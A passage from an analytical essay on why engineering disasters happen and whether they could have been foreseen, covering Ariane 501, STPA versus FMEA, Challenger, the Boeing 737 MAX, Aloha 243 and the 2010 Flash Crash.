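### Why nobody had protected the conversion

Programmers can protect a conversion, for example by replacing any value that is too large with the largest one that fits. The Ariane programmers had checked for conversions that might fail and found seven variables at risk. They protected only four, because each protection uses processing time and the project wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent. They left the other three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, because they believed these were physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

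That was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4. Several project partners had agreed to the decision, but the source code did not give the reason for it. The board also found that the volume of documentation had hidden the assumption from outside reviewers.

The alignment software was still running because of a feature designed for earlier Ariane rockets. If a countdown stopped in its last few seconds, a new alignment would take at least 45 minutes, and the rocket might miss a short launch window. Engineers therefore let alignment continue for 50 seconds after the units switched to flight mode, which gave the ground equipment time to take back control. On a normal launch, alignment therefore ran for about the first 40 seconds of flight. A launch team used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and could not use the feature, but the project kept it so that the software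 would match that of the earlier rockets.

The rule about stopping the processor also had a sensible origin. The Ariane programme had designed its backups to deal with random hardware faults, which are unlikely to strike both units on the same flight, so switching off the faulty unit and using the other is reasonable. But the two units on flight 501 ran the same software and sensed the same motion, so any value that overflowed in one would overflow in the other, a common-mode failure like the closed valves at Three Mile Island.

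### The tests that would have found it

The supplier's environmental tests of the guidance units went beyond what Ariane 5 required, but the supplier never tested the units with the new rocket's countdown and trajectory. The partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the units' specification. The board concluded that engineers could have exposed the fault by putting a unit on a turntable and feeding it simulated acceleration signals.

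The project had a second opportunity to find the error when it simulated complete flights. It had planned to include real guidance units but decided in 1992 to use software models instead, on the grounds that the units had already passed their own tests, the simulator could not match their precision, and only a model could imitate certain faults. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought the project had taken a definite risk, because such simulations should also check how the whole system works together. After the accident, engineers ran the units' software on a computer with the actual trajectory of flight 501, and the software failed in the same way.

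The loss was therefore much easier to foresee than the Tacoma Narrows collapse, but it was still not obvious. The reviews had dealt with thousands of other problems, and to find this one, someone would have had to check the trajectory against one variable in a function that Ariane 5 did not use.

In *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency announced that it would switch off alignment after lift-off, stop the processors from shutting down when they detected a fault, and test the units with real trajectories. These measures could not prevent every error in the data people gave the units. In early 2018 an Ariane 5 put two satellites into orbits tilted at about 21 degrees instead of 3, because someone had specified the wrong direction for the alignment.

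### How far the bridge analogy holds

Flight 501 resembles the bridge failures that Sibly and Walker described, in which designers extended a method past limits they had forgotten. The alignment software worked only up to a certain horizontal speed. Ariane 4 never came near that speed, so its flights did not reveal the limit, and the people who reused the software did not check for one. The board wanted the supplier of every mission-critical device to state such restrictions openly.

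Software differs from a bridge in ways that weaken the comparison. It does not rust or crack, so age and repeated use played no part in the Ariane 5 failure. It also usually gives no visible warning as it approaches a limit. The Tacoma Narrows deck moved for months before it collapsed, whereas the conversion works at 32,767 and fails at 32,768. The bridge designers had also stretched their methods over many years, while the rockets' horizontal speed increased in a single step from Ariane 4 to Ariane 5.

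The bigger difference is that the Ariane engineers needed no new science to foresee the failure. The Ariane partners had the trajectory before launch and could have compared a number from it with the software's limit, whereas Moisseiff had no theory of how wind could make a bridge deck twist.

*Put it in the contract*, an article on the lessons of Ariane, calls the loss "a reuse error". Its title refers to design by contract, a method in which programmers give each piece of software a checkable statement of the conditions it needs. Supporters argued that this method would probably have prevented the accident. Garlington (1997) disputes this in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*. A written limit of 32,767 would have helped only if someone had tested it against the new trajectory, but the partners had left that trajectory out.

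### Leveson on safety and reliability

*The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compares flight 501 with four spacecraft accidents from 1998 and 1999, including the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Leveson found that in most of them the hardware and software had met their specifications, but their combined behaviour was disastrous.

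Leveson and Thomas (2018) give a simpler example in the *STPA Handbook*. A car rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars on a ferry, the ship's movement set off the devices, which were working as designed. The cars could not drive off at the other end, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

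Leveson concludes that safety and reliability are different properties. A part is reliable if it dependably does its specified job. Safety is freedom from accidents, which depends on what the whole system does in its surroundings. Leveson wrote in Communications of the ACM that the guidance software was perfectly safe in Ariane 4. The same software helped to destroy Ariane 5 by doing what its specification required. Conversely, a lift that stops whenever a sensor gives a doubtful reading is unreliable, but its passengers are safe.

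Leveson describes high reliability as "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". In *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?*, a reliability engineer with more than 30 years in the field quotes this and accepts that the relationship is not direct, but still believes that the two are correlated. They are surely correlated for a part such as an aircraft's only engine, and Perrow thought that component failures caused far more accidents than interactions did. Leveson's point matters most for software and for systems with many connections.

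Leveson also argues, a little too strongly, that safe use of software in one environment tells us nothing about its safety in another. Ariane 4's flights were good evidence that the units could measure a rocket's motion, which they also had to do on Ariane 5, but no evidence of how they would behave at horizontal speeds that Ariane 4 never reached.

Leveson thinks the Ariane project had good reason to be reluctant to change old software, because changes often introduce errors. In 1998, controllers lost contact with SOHO, a satellite that observes the Sun, for four months after someone modified a procedure and left out a necessary command. The same year, Boeing adapted the guidance system of its Delta II rocket for the first Delta III. According to *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis of space launch vehicles* (Rising and Leveson, 2018), the new rocket tended to roll in a way that had not mattered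 on the Delta II. The guidance system treated the roll as an outside disturbance and used up the hydraulic fluid for steering the boosters, and the rocket was lost. Leveson recommends analysing reused software again in its new system, and rewriting it if that analysis would be too difficult or expensive.

### STAMP and STPA

Leveson's accident model, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), treats safety as a problem of control. A controller (a person, computer or organisation) acts on a process and receives feedback about it. The controller chooses its actions using a process model, its picture of the current state of things (Thomas 2024, *STPA Introduction*). At Three Mile Island, for example, the operators believed that the reactor had too much water.

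In this model, accidents happen when the controls do not keep the system within safe limits. A broken part can be the cause, but so can misleading feedback or two controllers that work against each other.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) uses the model to look for accidents in advance. Leveson and Thomas describe four steps, the first of which covers both losses and hazards. Applied to flight 501, the analysis might go like this:

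1. The analysts list the losses that the people involved want to avoid. These would include the rocket, its payload and the lives of people near the launch site.
2. They identify hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst outside conditions. One hazard is that the rocket flies at too steep an angle to the airflow. Reversing it gives a safety constraint: the rocket must keep that angle within what its structure can bear.
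3. They draw the control structure. The main computer controls the nozzles, and the guidance units give it feedback. Higher up, the project's partners control the design of the units through specifications and tests.
4. They look for unsafe control actions. For each command, they ask whether it would be dangerous to leave it out, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to continue it for too long or stop too soon. Here it would be dangerous for the main computer to swivel the nozzles fully while the rocket is on course.
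5. They work out causal scenarios that could produce each unsafe action. The main computer might receive data that does not describe the flight. An active unit might send such data after shutting down, and the backup might already have shut down for the same reason.

The analysts could get this far without thinking of the horizontal bias. They might then require the units to keep sending their best estimate after any error, which is close to what the inquiry board recommended. However, it is easy to choose the right scenario when we already know how the rocket was lost.

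An older method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), starts from the parts. Engineers list the ways each part can fail and the effect of each failure. They then rate each failure's severity, its likelihood and how hard it is to detect, often from 1 to 10, and multiply the ratings. A failure rated 10, 2 and 3 scores 60, and engineers deal with the highest scores first.

An FMEA of Ariane 5 would probably have included a guidance unit that stops working, with the backup as the remedy. It would have been less likely to include a unit that stops as its specification requires. Leveson says engineers developed FMEA for hardware that wears out at random, and that it is not very effective against design errors, the only kind of error software has.

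### Whether STPA finds more

The evidence for STPA includes a controlled experiment. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared STPA with FMEA and fault tree analysis, which works back from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. The students had two hours of training in a method and then up to two hours to identify safety requirements for the software.

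| Method | Share of all requirements found | Share of requirement types found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 min |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 min |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 min |

STPA produced about a third more requirements than FMEA and took about a quarter longer. But the experiment was small. Each group combined its findings into one list, so each method's results come from only three lists. The researchers measured the lists against everything the students had found, so they could not detect what all the students missed. They also sorted the requirements into types partly using a scheme from one of Leveson's books, which may have favoured STPA.

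Engineers have also compared the methods on real systems. When analysts applied STPA to a Japanese cargo spacecraft, they found every hazard in NASA's fault tree, as well as causes it lacked, such as crew mistakes and delayed commands. Rising and Leveson report that two people spent three months on an STPA analysis of the American missile defence system and found so many new problems that fixing them took six months.

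Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison STPA found everything the older methods found, and more, and that it cost much less. However, they helped develop the method, and the Stuttgart students, who were new to it, took longer with STPA than with either alternative. A longer list of causes is also not necessarily better, because some of the additions may be trivial or very unlikely. The missile defence study is more persuasive on this point, since the agency thought the problems were worth fixing.

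### The limits of STPA

It is hard to show that any method finds all the causes of a hazard. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) suggests comparing the causes analysts predicted with the hazards people reported over a system's lifetime, which could take decades.

STPA gives analysts questions, but they still have to think of the answers. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, point out that organisations miss risks partly through limited imagination, because a real system can do more than its designers assume. An STPA team that shared the Ariane partners' confidence in the guidance units might have drawn them as a single box and not asked what could make both stop. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that a more detailed version of STPA for machine learning identified more hazards than the ordinary version,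 but took longer. Finding causal scenarios is the step that depends most on the analysts, and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, presents a newer way to do it that users had been testing for eight years.

STPA also does not produce a probability. American launch authorities commonly require no more than one expected public casualty per 10,000 launches, and a list of scenarios cannot show that a rocket meets this limit. Leveson and Thomas reply that software does not fail at random, so a failure probability for it has little meaning. They also distrust some of the failure rates that engineers calculate for hardware. A battery manufacturer estimated that cells in its aircraft batteries would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

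That is a good reason to be careful with probabilities, but engineers with a hundred scenarios and a limited budget still have to decide which to address first. They can rank the scenarios by how bad the loss would be, as Leveson and Thomas suggest, but that ranking does not separate likely disasters from remote ones. Engineers can use failure records to estimate how likely a part is to wear out or break. With something like the horizontal bias, they would do better to find the software's limit and check whether the rocket will exceed it.

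## Challenger and the Boeing 737 MAX: dangers that some people knew about

In the Ariane 5 project, different people held the facts that would have revealed the danger, and nobody put them together. By contrast, engineers had described the dangers to their colleagues before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 and before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. These cases are a good test of whether disasters that supposedly nobody anticipated were really surprises.

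### The O-ring record

Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to one leaking joint in the right-hand booster rocket and found no evidence that any other part of the shuttle had contributed. Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, built the boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup in case the first leaked, and putty shielded them from the hot gas.

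Thiokol had based the design on the Titan III, one of the most reliable solid-fuel rockets ever made. But the Titan's insulation fitted tightly at each joint, so its single O-ring did not normally have to hold back the full pressure of the burning fuel. The shuttle's two rings had to hold back that pressure with only putty in front of them. The shuttle's joint was also longer, to make room for the second ring, and bent more easily. Thiokol expected the pressure at ignition to squeeze the joint shut, but in a 1977 test the joint opened by up to a twentieth of an inch, so the rings would have to spring outwards to fill a widening gap.

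Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the joint's design unchanged was "unacceptable". He also drafted two memos for a superior to sign, and the commission found no reply to either. Thiokol doubted that the joint's movement would cause serious trouble, and the shuttle began flying in 1981 with the same basic joint.

| Date | What engineers found | How managers responded |
|---|---|---|
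| November 1981 | On the second flight, hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a first ring. | They did not report it at the top-level review before the next flight. |
| December 1982 | Tests confirmed that the second ring might not seal once the joint had opened. | They stopped classing the joint as having a backup, then waived the rule that required one. |
| February 1984 | Two first rings had eroded on one flight. | They accepted erosion of up to 0.090 inches, the most they thought possible, because a ring with 0.095 inches missing had held in a test. |
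| January 1985 | On the coldest flight so far, at 53°F (12°C), gas got past first rings and heated a second one. | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable". |
| June 1985 | A first ring at a rocket nozzle had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. The second ring had eroded too. | Marshall imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar to flying, and waived it for every later flight. |

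The limit that managers accepted in 1984 left a margin of about 5 per cent. The designers had expected no erosion at all, so this was not a factor of safety in the usual sense. A year later the nozzle ring eroded by nearly twice the supposed maximum. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, that this cast doubt on the same analysis for the joints between segments. Mulloy answered that the nozzle ring had probably been faulty from the start and that a weak leak test had missed it.

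The leak test contributed to the problem. Technicians pumped air between the two rings to check that they sealed, but the putty could hide a leak, so NASA raised the pressure. The higher pressure made more holes in the putty, and at ignition jets of hot gas passed through them and burned the rings. As the test pressure at the nozzles rose from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with nozzle-ring problems rose from 12 to 56 and then 88 per cent. Like the extra support under Galileo's column, the precaution did damage through its effect on other parts, but here the engineers knew about the effect and accepted it.

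### The night before the launch

Cold rubber springs back slowly. In early 1985 Thiokol squeezed an O-ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart, roughly imitating the way a joint opens. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. In August the company told Marshall that a joint's second ring had a slight chance of sealing if it had not done so within a third of a second after ignition.

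Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had warned the company's vice president of engineering in July that if another joint failed as the nozzle joint had, the result could be "a catastrophe of the highest order". Thiokol set up a task force but gave it little help. Robert Ebeling, a manager working with the team, began an October report with the word "HELP!" and told the team that the company should stop shipping motors. He told the commission that he had voiced this concern, but "not to the right people".

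The joints were about 31°F (−1°C) when Challenger launched, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, Thiokol's engineers warned the night before that the cold could freeze the O-rings and cause a disaster. Company executives and Marshall's project managers rejected their calls for a delay.

That night the managers compared the temperatures of only the flights with damaged rings, which ranged from 53 to 75 degrees with no obvious pattern. The Presidential Commission later added the flights without damage and found that rings in the joints between segments had been damaged on all four flights at 63 degrees or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66 or above. (The boosters from one of those 20 sank, so nobody knows whether their rings were damaged.) If temperature made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 250 chance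 that the seven flights with damage would include all four of the coldest.

The stronger leak test complicates this, because all four cold flights came after NASA introduced it on those joints. But six of the 15 flights from then on had damage, including all four cold ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance of all four being among the six would still be only about 1 in 90. The managers had these figures, and a complete list would have given them a good reason to wait.

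Some of the most senior people, including Jesse Moore, who ran NASA's space flight office, and Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, did not know that Thiokol's engineers were worried about the cold. NASA headquarters had received a detailed briefing on the O-rings in August 1985, but the briefing concluded that the shuttle was safe to fly. Five days before the launch, staff at Marshall mistakenly marked the O-ring problem as closed in the tracking system, so it did not come up as an open constraint at the final review.

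### Normalization of deviance

In a 1996 study of the launch decision, the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained the O-ring history as what she called the **normalization of deviance**, the gradual acceptance of warning signs as ordinary because no disaster has yet followed. When an unexpected kind of damage appears, engineers find a plausible cause and work out how much damage the part can stand. The next flights return safely, which seems to confirm the analysis, and people then judge new damage against the old damage instead of against the original design. Mulloy agreed when a member of the commission suggested that the amount of erosion accepted for flight had risen along with the erosion itself.

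On this account the managers knew that gas was burning the rings but thought they understood how far the damage could go, so they did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. Michael Weeks, the NASA official who approved the 1983 waiver, recalled that people considered the boosters "one of the least worrisome things we had in the program".

Vaughan's explanation fits the years from 1981 to 1985 well. It explains the night before the launch less fully, because Boisjoly and his colleagues had seen the same safe landings but had not come to accept the O-ring damage. They could object but had no power to stop the launch. Kroll and colleagues therefore use Challenger to show that an organisation needs more than a culture that permits dissent.

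### How MCAS brought down two airliners

The first 737 was certified in 1967. The MAX, its fourth generation, had larger engines in a different position, which affected the aircraft's stability in certain conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack (the angle at which the wings meet the air) was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The MAX had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS relied on only one of them.

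Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. It acted only if the aircraft was also pulling a high g-force, so a false angle reading alone could not set it off. In 2016 engineers extended it to low speeds, dropped the g-force condition and let it move the stabilizer about four times as far each time it activated. One faulty sensor could then cause MCAS to push the nose down hard soon after take-off.

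The fullest account of the crashes and Boeing's decisions is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In October 2018 a mechanic fitted a replacement sensor to a MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air. On the plane's next flight, the sensor gave a false reading and MCAS began forcing the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to use two switches that cut power to the stabilizer. They landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches.

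The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before they lost control, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019 a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX gave false readings soon after take-off. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing 157 people.

The crashes were interaction failures because they required more than the component failures behind the false readings. The software also relied on one sensor and kept repeating its command, and Boeing had not told the pilots about the software. An alert for disagreement between the two sensors might have helped, but Business Jet Traveler reported that it did not work on about 80 per cent of the fleet.

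Some critics blamed the pilots and the airlines. Lion Air did have a poor safety record, but the captain and first officer who died had more than 9,000 hours on 737s between them. The previous day's crew had saved the aircraft, but they had an extra person in the cockpit.

### What Boeing knew and what it told the regulator

Boeing was rushing to compete with the Airbus A320neo and wanted airlines to avoid the cost of retraining their pilots. In 2013 its staff planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing function, so that it would attract less scrutiny from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and require less training. The company did not class MCAS as critical to safety. It also pointed to the system's good record on a military tanker, although Kroll and colleagues note important differences between the two.

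Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond to this kind of fault within four seconds. In a Boeing simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and found the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA or the airlines about this result, and no rule required it to.

The FAA delegates much of its checking to employees of the manufacturer, who act on the FAA's behalf. In 2016 one of these employees raised concerns inside Boeing about false sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, the two problems that later caused both crashes. Colleagues dismissed the concerns or did not investigate them thoroughly, and the employee did not pass them on to the FAA. The committee also found that the MAX's chief project engineer had approved MCAS without fully understanding it.

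The House Committee report's account of who knew what before the first crash is fairly solid. Democratic staff who were arguing for tighter regulation wrote it, but they had about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA and others, and the ten-second test comes from Boeing's documents. After the first crash, both Boeing and the FAA knew that a bad sensor could set off MCAS, yet the aircraft kept flying for four and a half months. The FAA grounded it three days after the second crash.

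### The argument that disasters are foreseeable

Kroll and colleagues think these cases are typical. In their view, people knew about the hazards behind major disasters but did not act, for social, political and economic reasons. Companies reward growth, tight schedules reduce safety margins, and employees learn not to report bad news. Kroll and colleagues call it a misconception that major disasters are freak results of unforeseeable interactions.

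One of their examples is Silicon Valley Bank. Its risk staff ran a test that showed how badly a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank, and they responded by changing the test's assumptions. About two and a half years later, in 2023, rates had risen and the bank collapsed after selling bonds at a loss.

The House committee describes another case, the battery fires that grounded Boeing's 787 in 2013. During certification, an FAA engineer had proposed putting the batteries in a steel container. Managers left the decision to Boeing's delegated staff, who concluded that the aircraft met the rules without one. After the fires, the FAA required the container.

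In the 1970s, the British sociologist Barry Turner concluded from a study of a series of disasters that each had an **incubation period**, in which events that conflicted with accepted beliefs about danger built up while people overlooked or misread them. By this measure, the Challenger disaster's incubation period lasted more than eight years, from the 1977 test to the launch. Turner called disasters failures of foresight, though he accepted that acting on the warnings was often extremely difficult.

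The evidence shows that a complicated accident is not necessarily a surprise. The MAX crashes came from an interaction whose main elements a Boeing employee had identified two years earlier. Perrow's theory was about interactions that operators cannot foresee or understand, so it does not cover one that someone has already described.

But Kroll and colleagues do not show that most disasters had warnings. They chose well-known cases to illustrate their lessons, and a list of disasters with warnings cannot show how many had none. Elsewhere in the article, they draw on Perrow and write that working parts can cause disasters by interacting in unforeseen ways, and that designers would probably have changed a system if they had foreseen how it would fail. Both accounts can be true if they describe different disasters, but then people could have foreseen only some of them.

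### What hindsight does to warnings

Ignored warnings also look clearer after a disaster than they did before it. Perrow made this argument about the reports that nuclear plants sent to their regulator. A manager who stopped work for every objection as serious as the ignored ones might have to stop hundreds of times to prevent one accident.

FAA specialists warned about a danger in the MAX that played no part in either crash. They thought that debris from a broken engine could damage the cable controlling the rudder. At least 18 officials, 13 of them technical experts, recommended against accepting Boeing's design, but their superiors accepted it. If debris had cut the cable on a MAX and caused a crash, the specialists' objection would now be famous as an ignored warning.

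The objection from hindsight partly applies to Challenger too, because the effect of cold was not obvious without the full list of flights. The deepest erosion in any joint between segments came on a 70-degree flight in 1981, and there was further damage at 75 degrees in 1985. But nobody needed hindsight to see that the joint mattered, because managers had already picked this warning out from the others. Marshall had classed the joint as a part whose failure could kill the crew, and it had imposed the launch constraint six months before the accident.

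Boeing's simulator result was equally hard to mistake for routine noise. The test pilot had described it with the most serious term available, and Boeing could have checked it by having more pilots repeat the test.

### Aloha 243 and accidents that nobody could have expected

A more radical reply is that some accidents come with no warning to ignore. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, calls these **epistemic accidents**. They happen because a well-founded engineering belief turns out to be false. Tests cannot remove this risk, because engineers rely on the theories they are testing to decide which features of the real world a test should include.

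Downer's main example is Aloha Airlines flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot section of its roof over Hawaii on 28 April 1988. A flight attendant was swept out and died, but the pilots landed the plane.

Boeing had designed the aircraft to survive a tear in its skin. Strips of metal divided the skin into panels about 10 inches square, so that a crack would turn at the edge of a panel and open a small flap, which would let the air out safely. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long, and engineers believed that inspectors would find any crack well before it reached that length.

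Two sets of tests supported the design. Boeing's engineers drove a pair of 15-inch blades into a pressurised section of fuselage, and the skin flapped open as they had predicted. They also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice its planned life, without producing a major crack.

The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old and had flown short routes in warm, salty air. The glue between its metal sheets had not bonded properly. Salt water crept into the gaps, the corrosion strained the rivets, and tiny cracks formed around a row of rivet holes. These cracks joined very quickly into one that was too long for the strips to stop. The test fuselage was new, dry and properly glued, so it could not have failed this way. Boeing later tested an old fuselage, but that one had sound glue and had not flown in Hawaii.

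Downer contrasts such accidents with the kind Perrow described, in which minor faults combine by bad luck. That combination may never happen again, and engineers learn little from it about any one part. A false belief about metal affects every aircraft of the same design, so the accident is likely to recur until someone finds the cause. Engineers changed how they inspect ageing aircraft after Aloha, and there has been no similar accident since. Epistemic accidents are also more likely with new materials and designs, because engineers have less experience with them to correct their theories.

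Aloha is a good but imperfect example. Engineers already knew that early 737s had bonding faults that could crack the skin, and the official investigators criticised the airline's maintenance. A test on an old, badly bonded aircraft from a salty climate might have revealed the danger. Downer answers that engineers would have needed to know which of countless combinations of age, weather and manufacturing faults to test. His answer is convincing about how fast the cracks joined, which surprised the whole industry, but less convincing about the cracks themselves.

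Downer also goes too far in treating these accidents as unavoidable. No test can guarantee that a theory is right, but an affordable test might still have exposed a particular mistake. Engineers can also limit the harm from mistakes they have not found, for example by retiring aircraft early.

Even Downer does not put the 737 MAX in this category. His article *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* attributes the plane's crashes to avoidable shortcomings in the design. The article discusses a panel that blew off another MAX in January 2024, apparently because someone had left out its bolts. Downer finds such an ordinary mistake alarming because most airliner accidents that are the manufacturer's fault come from errors hidden in tests and models.

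Downer can find plenty of examples, and so can Kroll and colleagues, which may be because industries differ in how far they have dealt with their ordinary mistakes. For a system that may fail once in 10,000 hours, engineers have to understand what is likely to happen in 10,000 hours. The critical systems of an airliner fail less than once in a billion hours, so extremely rare conditions matter. An industry that still makes ordinary mistakes will mostly have accidents that someone could have predicted. As it deals with those mistakes, a larger share of its remaining accidents will come from things nobody knew.

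### Three grades of foresight

It is more useful to ask who knew about a danger than whether it was foreseeable, because the remedy depends on the answer.

| Who knew before the accident | Examples | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The joining cracks on Aloha 243 | Testing worn equipment from harsh conditions, changing proven designs slowly, investigating small failures |
| Someone, but not the people deciding | The misleading water level at Three Mile Island; the fears about cold, for NASA's top officials | A duty to report dangerous test results, and a direct route to someone who can stop the work |
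| The people deciding, who accepted it | O-ring erosion, for Marshall's managers; the MAX between its two crashes | A limit fixed in advance, which the people under pressure cannot waive |

To judge how far an accident was foreseen, investigators can look for the earliest record of the danger, find out whether it reached anyone with the power to act, and see what that person did. They also have to decide how specific the record must be. Nearly every structural failure was foreseen if "metal cracks" is enough, and none was if the record must give the date and flight number. A reasonable standard is that the warning was specific enough for someone to know what to do. The warning that Challenger's seals might fail in the cold was a reason to wait for a warmer day, whereas the knowledge that old fuselages crack was only a reason for Aloha to carry out inspections, which it was already doing.

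An accident that nobody foresaw may still have been easy to prevent. No one on the Ariane 5 project knew that the guidance software would fail, but its engineers could have found out by comparing two numbers they already had. The Aloha engineers would have had to discover something new about how metal breaks to foresee their accident.

When some people knew about a danger but the decision-makers did not, the remedy also depends on why the warning didn't reach them. The warnings before Three Mile Island got lost between departments, and a better reporting system might have delivered them. Boeing kept its simulator result from the FAA, so a better reporting system would not have been enough without a rule requiring the company to use it.

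When the people in charge already know about a danger, more information may not change their minds. Kroll and colleagues argue that an organisation should agree beforehand which concerns will be decisive, so that engineers do not have to win the argument again each time. NASA's launch constraint was something like this, but Mulloy, who had imposed it, could also waive it.

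## The 2010 Flash Crash: trading programs that reacted to one another

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 or 6 per cent in under five minutes, with no news to explain the fall, and most had recovered within about half an hour. NASA and Boeing each had managers who could stop the work, but nobody had designed the stock market as a whole or was in charge of all the computer programs trading in it. Those programs belonged to competing firms, which kept the programs' rules secret.

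Staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), took almost five months to reconstruct the afternoon in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Gregg Berman, an SEC adviser who worked on the investigation, says in a speech, *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (2010), that it took this long because every stock exchange kept its records in its own format, and a dedicated team needed three months to combine them.

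### A sale with one rule

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract traded in Chicago whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Bad news from Europe had made investors nervous. Traders had orders waiting to buy about 100,000 E-minis in the morning, but fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against a further fall. Its program was set to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded across the market in the previous minute, with no minimum price or time. The CFTC and SEC report that the company had earlier made a sale of similar size using both people and programs, and had taken price and time into account as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours to sell, whereas this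 time the program finished in about 20 minutes.

The design tied sales to volume on the assumption that a busy market has plenty of buyers. This is usually true, but it stopped being true that afternoon. Many of the contracts went first to high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and try never to hold much. They soon resold the contracts, often to one another, and each resale counted as volume. In one 14-second stretch just before 2:45:28, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

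So trading volume rose while orders to buy were running out, much as the water level in the pressurizer at Three Mile Island rose while the core was losing water. Orders to buy had dropped to about 15,000 contracts by 2:40 and to about 1,000 five minutes later. Traders could easily miss this because, Berman says, the number of orders close to the current price, which they could see, had stayed steady for most of the day. The decline showed up only in the full list, which included orders further from the current price.

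### The loop in numbers

A simple model shows how selling can feed on itself. Suppose other traders exchange 20,000 contracts a minute, and each contract that the program sells changes hands *m* times within the minute, counting the program's own sale. If the market trades *V* contracts in one minute, it trades

20,000 + 0.09 × *m* × *V*

in the next. The table gives the number of contracts the program sells each minute. (The figures are invented.)

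| Minute | Nobody resells (*m* = 1) | Each contract trades 6 times | Each contract trades 12 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 1,962 | 2,772 | 3,744 |
| 3 | 1,977 | 3,297 | 5,844 |
| 4 | 1,978 | 3,580 | 8,111 |
| 5 | 1,978 | 3,733 | 10,560 |

If nobody resells, the program's sales soon settle at just under 2,000 contracts a minute. With six trades per contract, they settle at about 3,900, and with twelve they never settle. The threshold is 1 ÷ 0.09, or about 11 trades per contract. Above that, each increase in sales causes a larger one in the next minute, just as each swing of the Millennium Bridge led to a larger one once enough people were walking on it.

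The loop could have done harm even if the real market never crossed this threshold, because a loop that eventually settles can still push sales above what buyers are ready to take. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in its first 13 minutes, an average of 2,700 a minute. A cap of 250 contracts a minute would have broken the loop and spread the sale over five hours.

### How the fall spread to shares

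Some traders bought the cheap futures and at the same time sold shares, or units in funds that track the same index, to profit from the difference in price. This is normally useful because it keeps prices in the two markets close together. On 6 May it spread the selling from Chicago to the stock market within minutes, an example of what Perrow calls tight coupling.

The strangest prices came after 2:45, when the futures were already recovering. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in about three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, *The Flash Crash*, 2016). Over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 shares and funds, took place at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 prices, and the exchanges later cancelled them. Many of these trades came from ordinary investors who had left orders to sell if a price dropped to a certain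 level. With real buyers gone, such orders could be matched with a stub quote, an offer at an absurd price such as a penny. Market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell, posted stub quotes because they had to quote some price, and never expected anyone to accept them.

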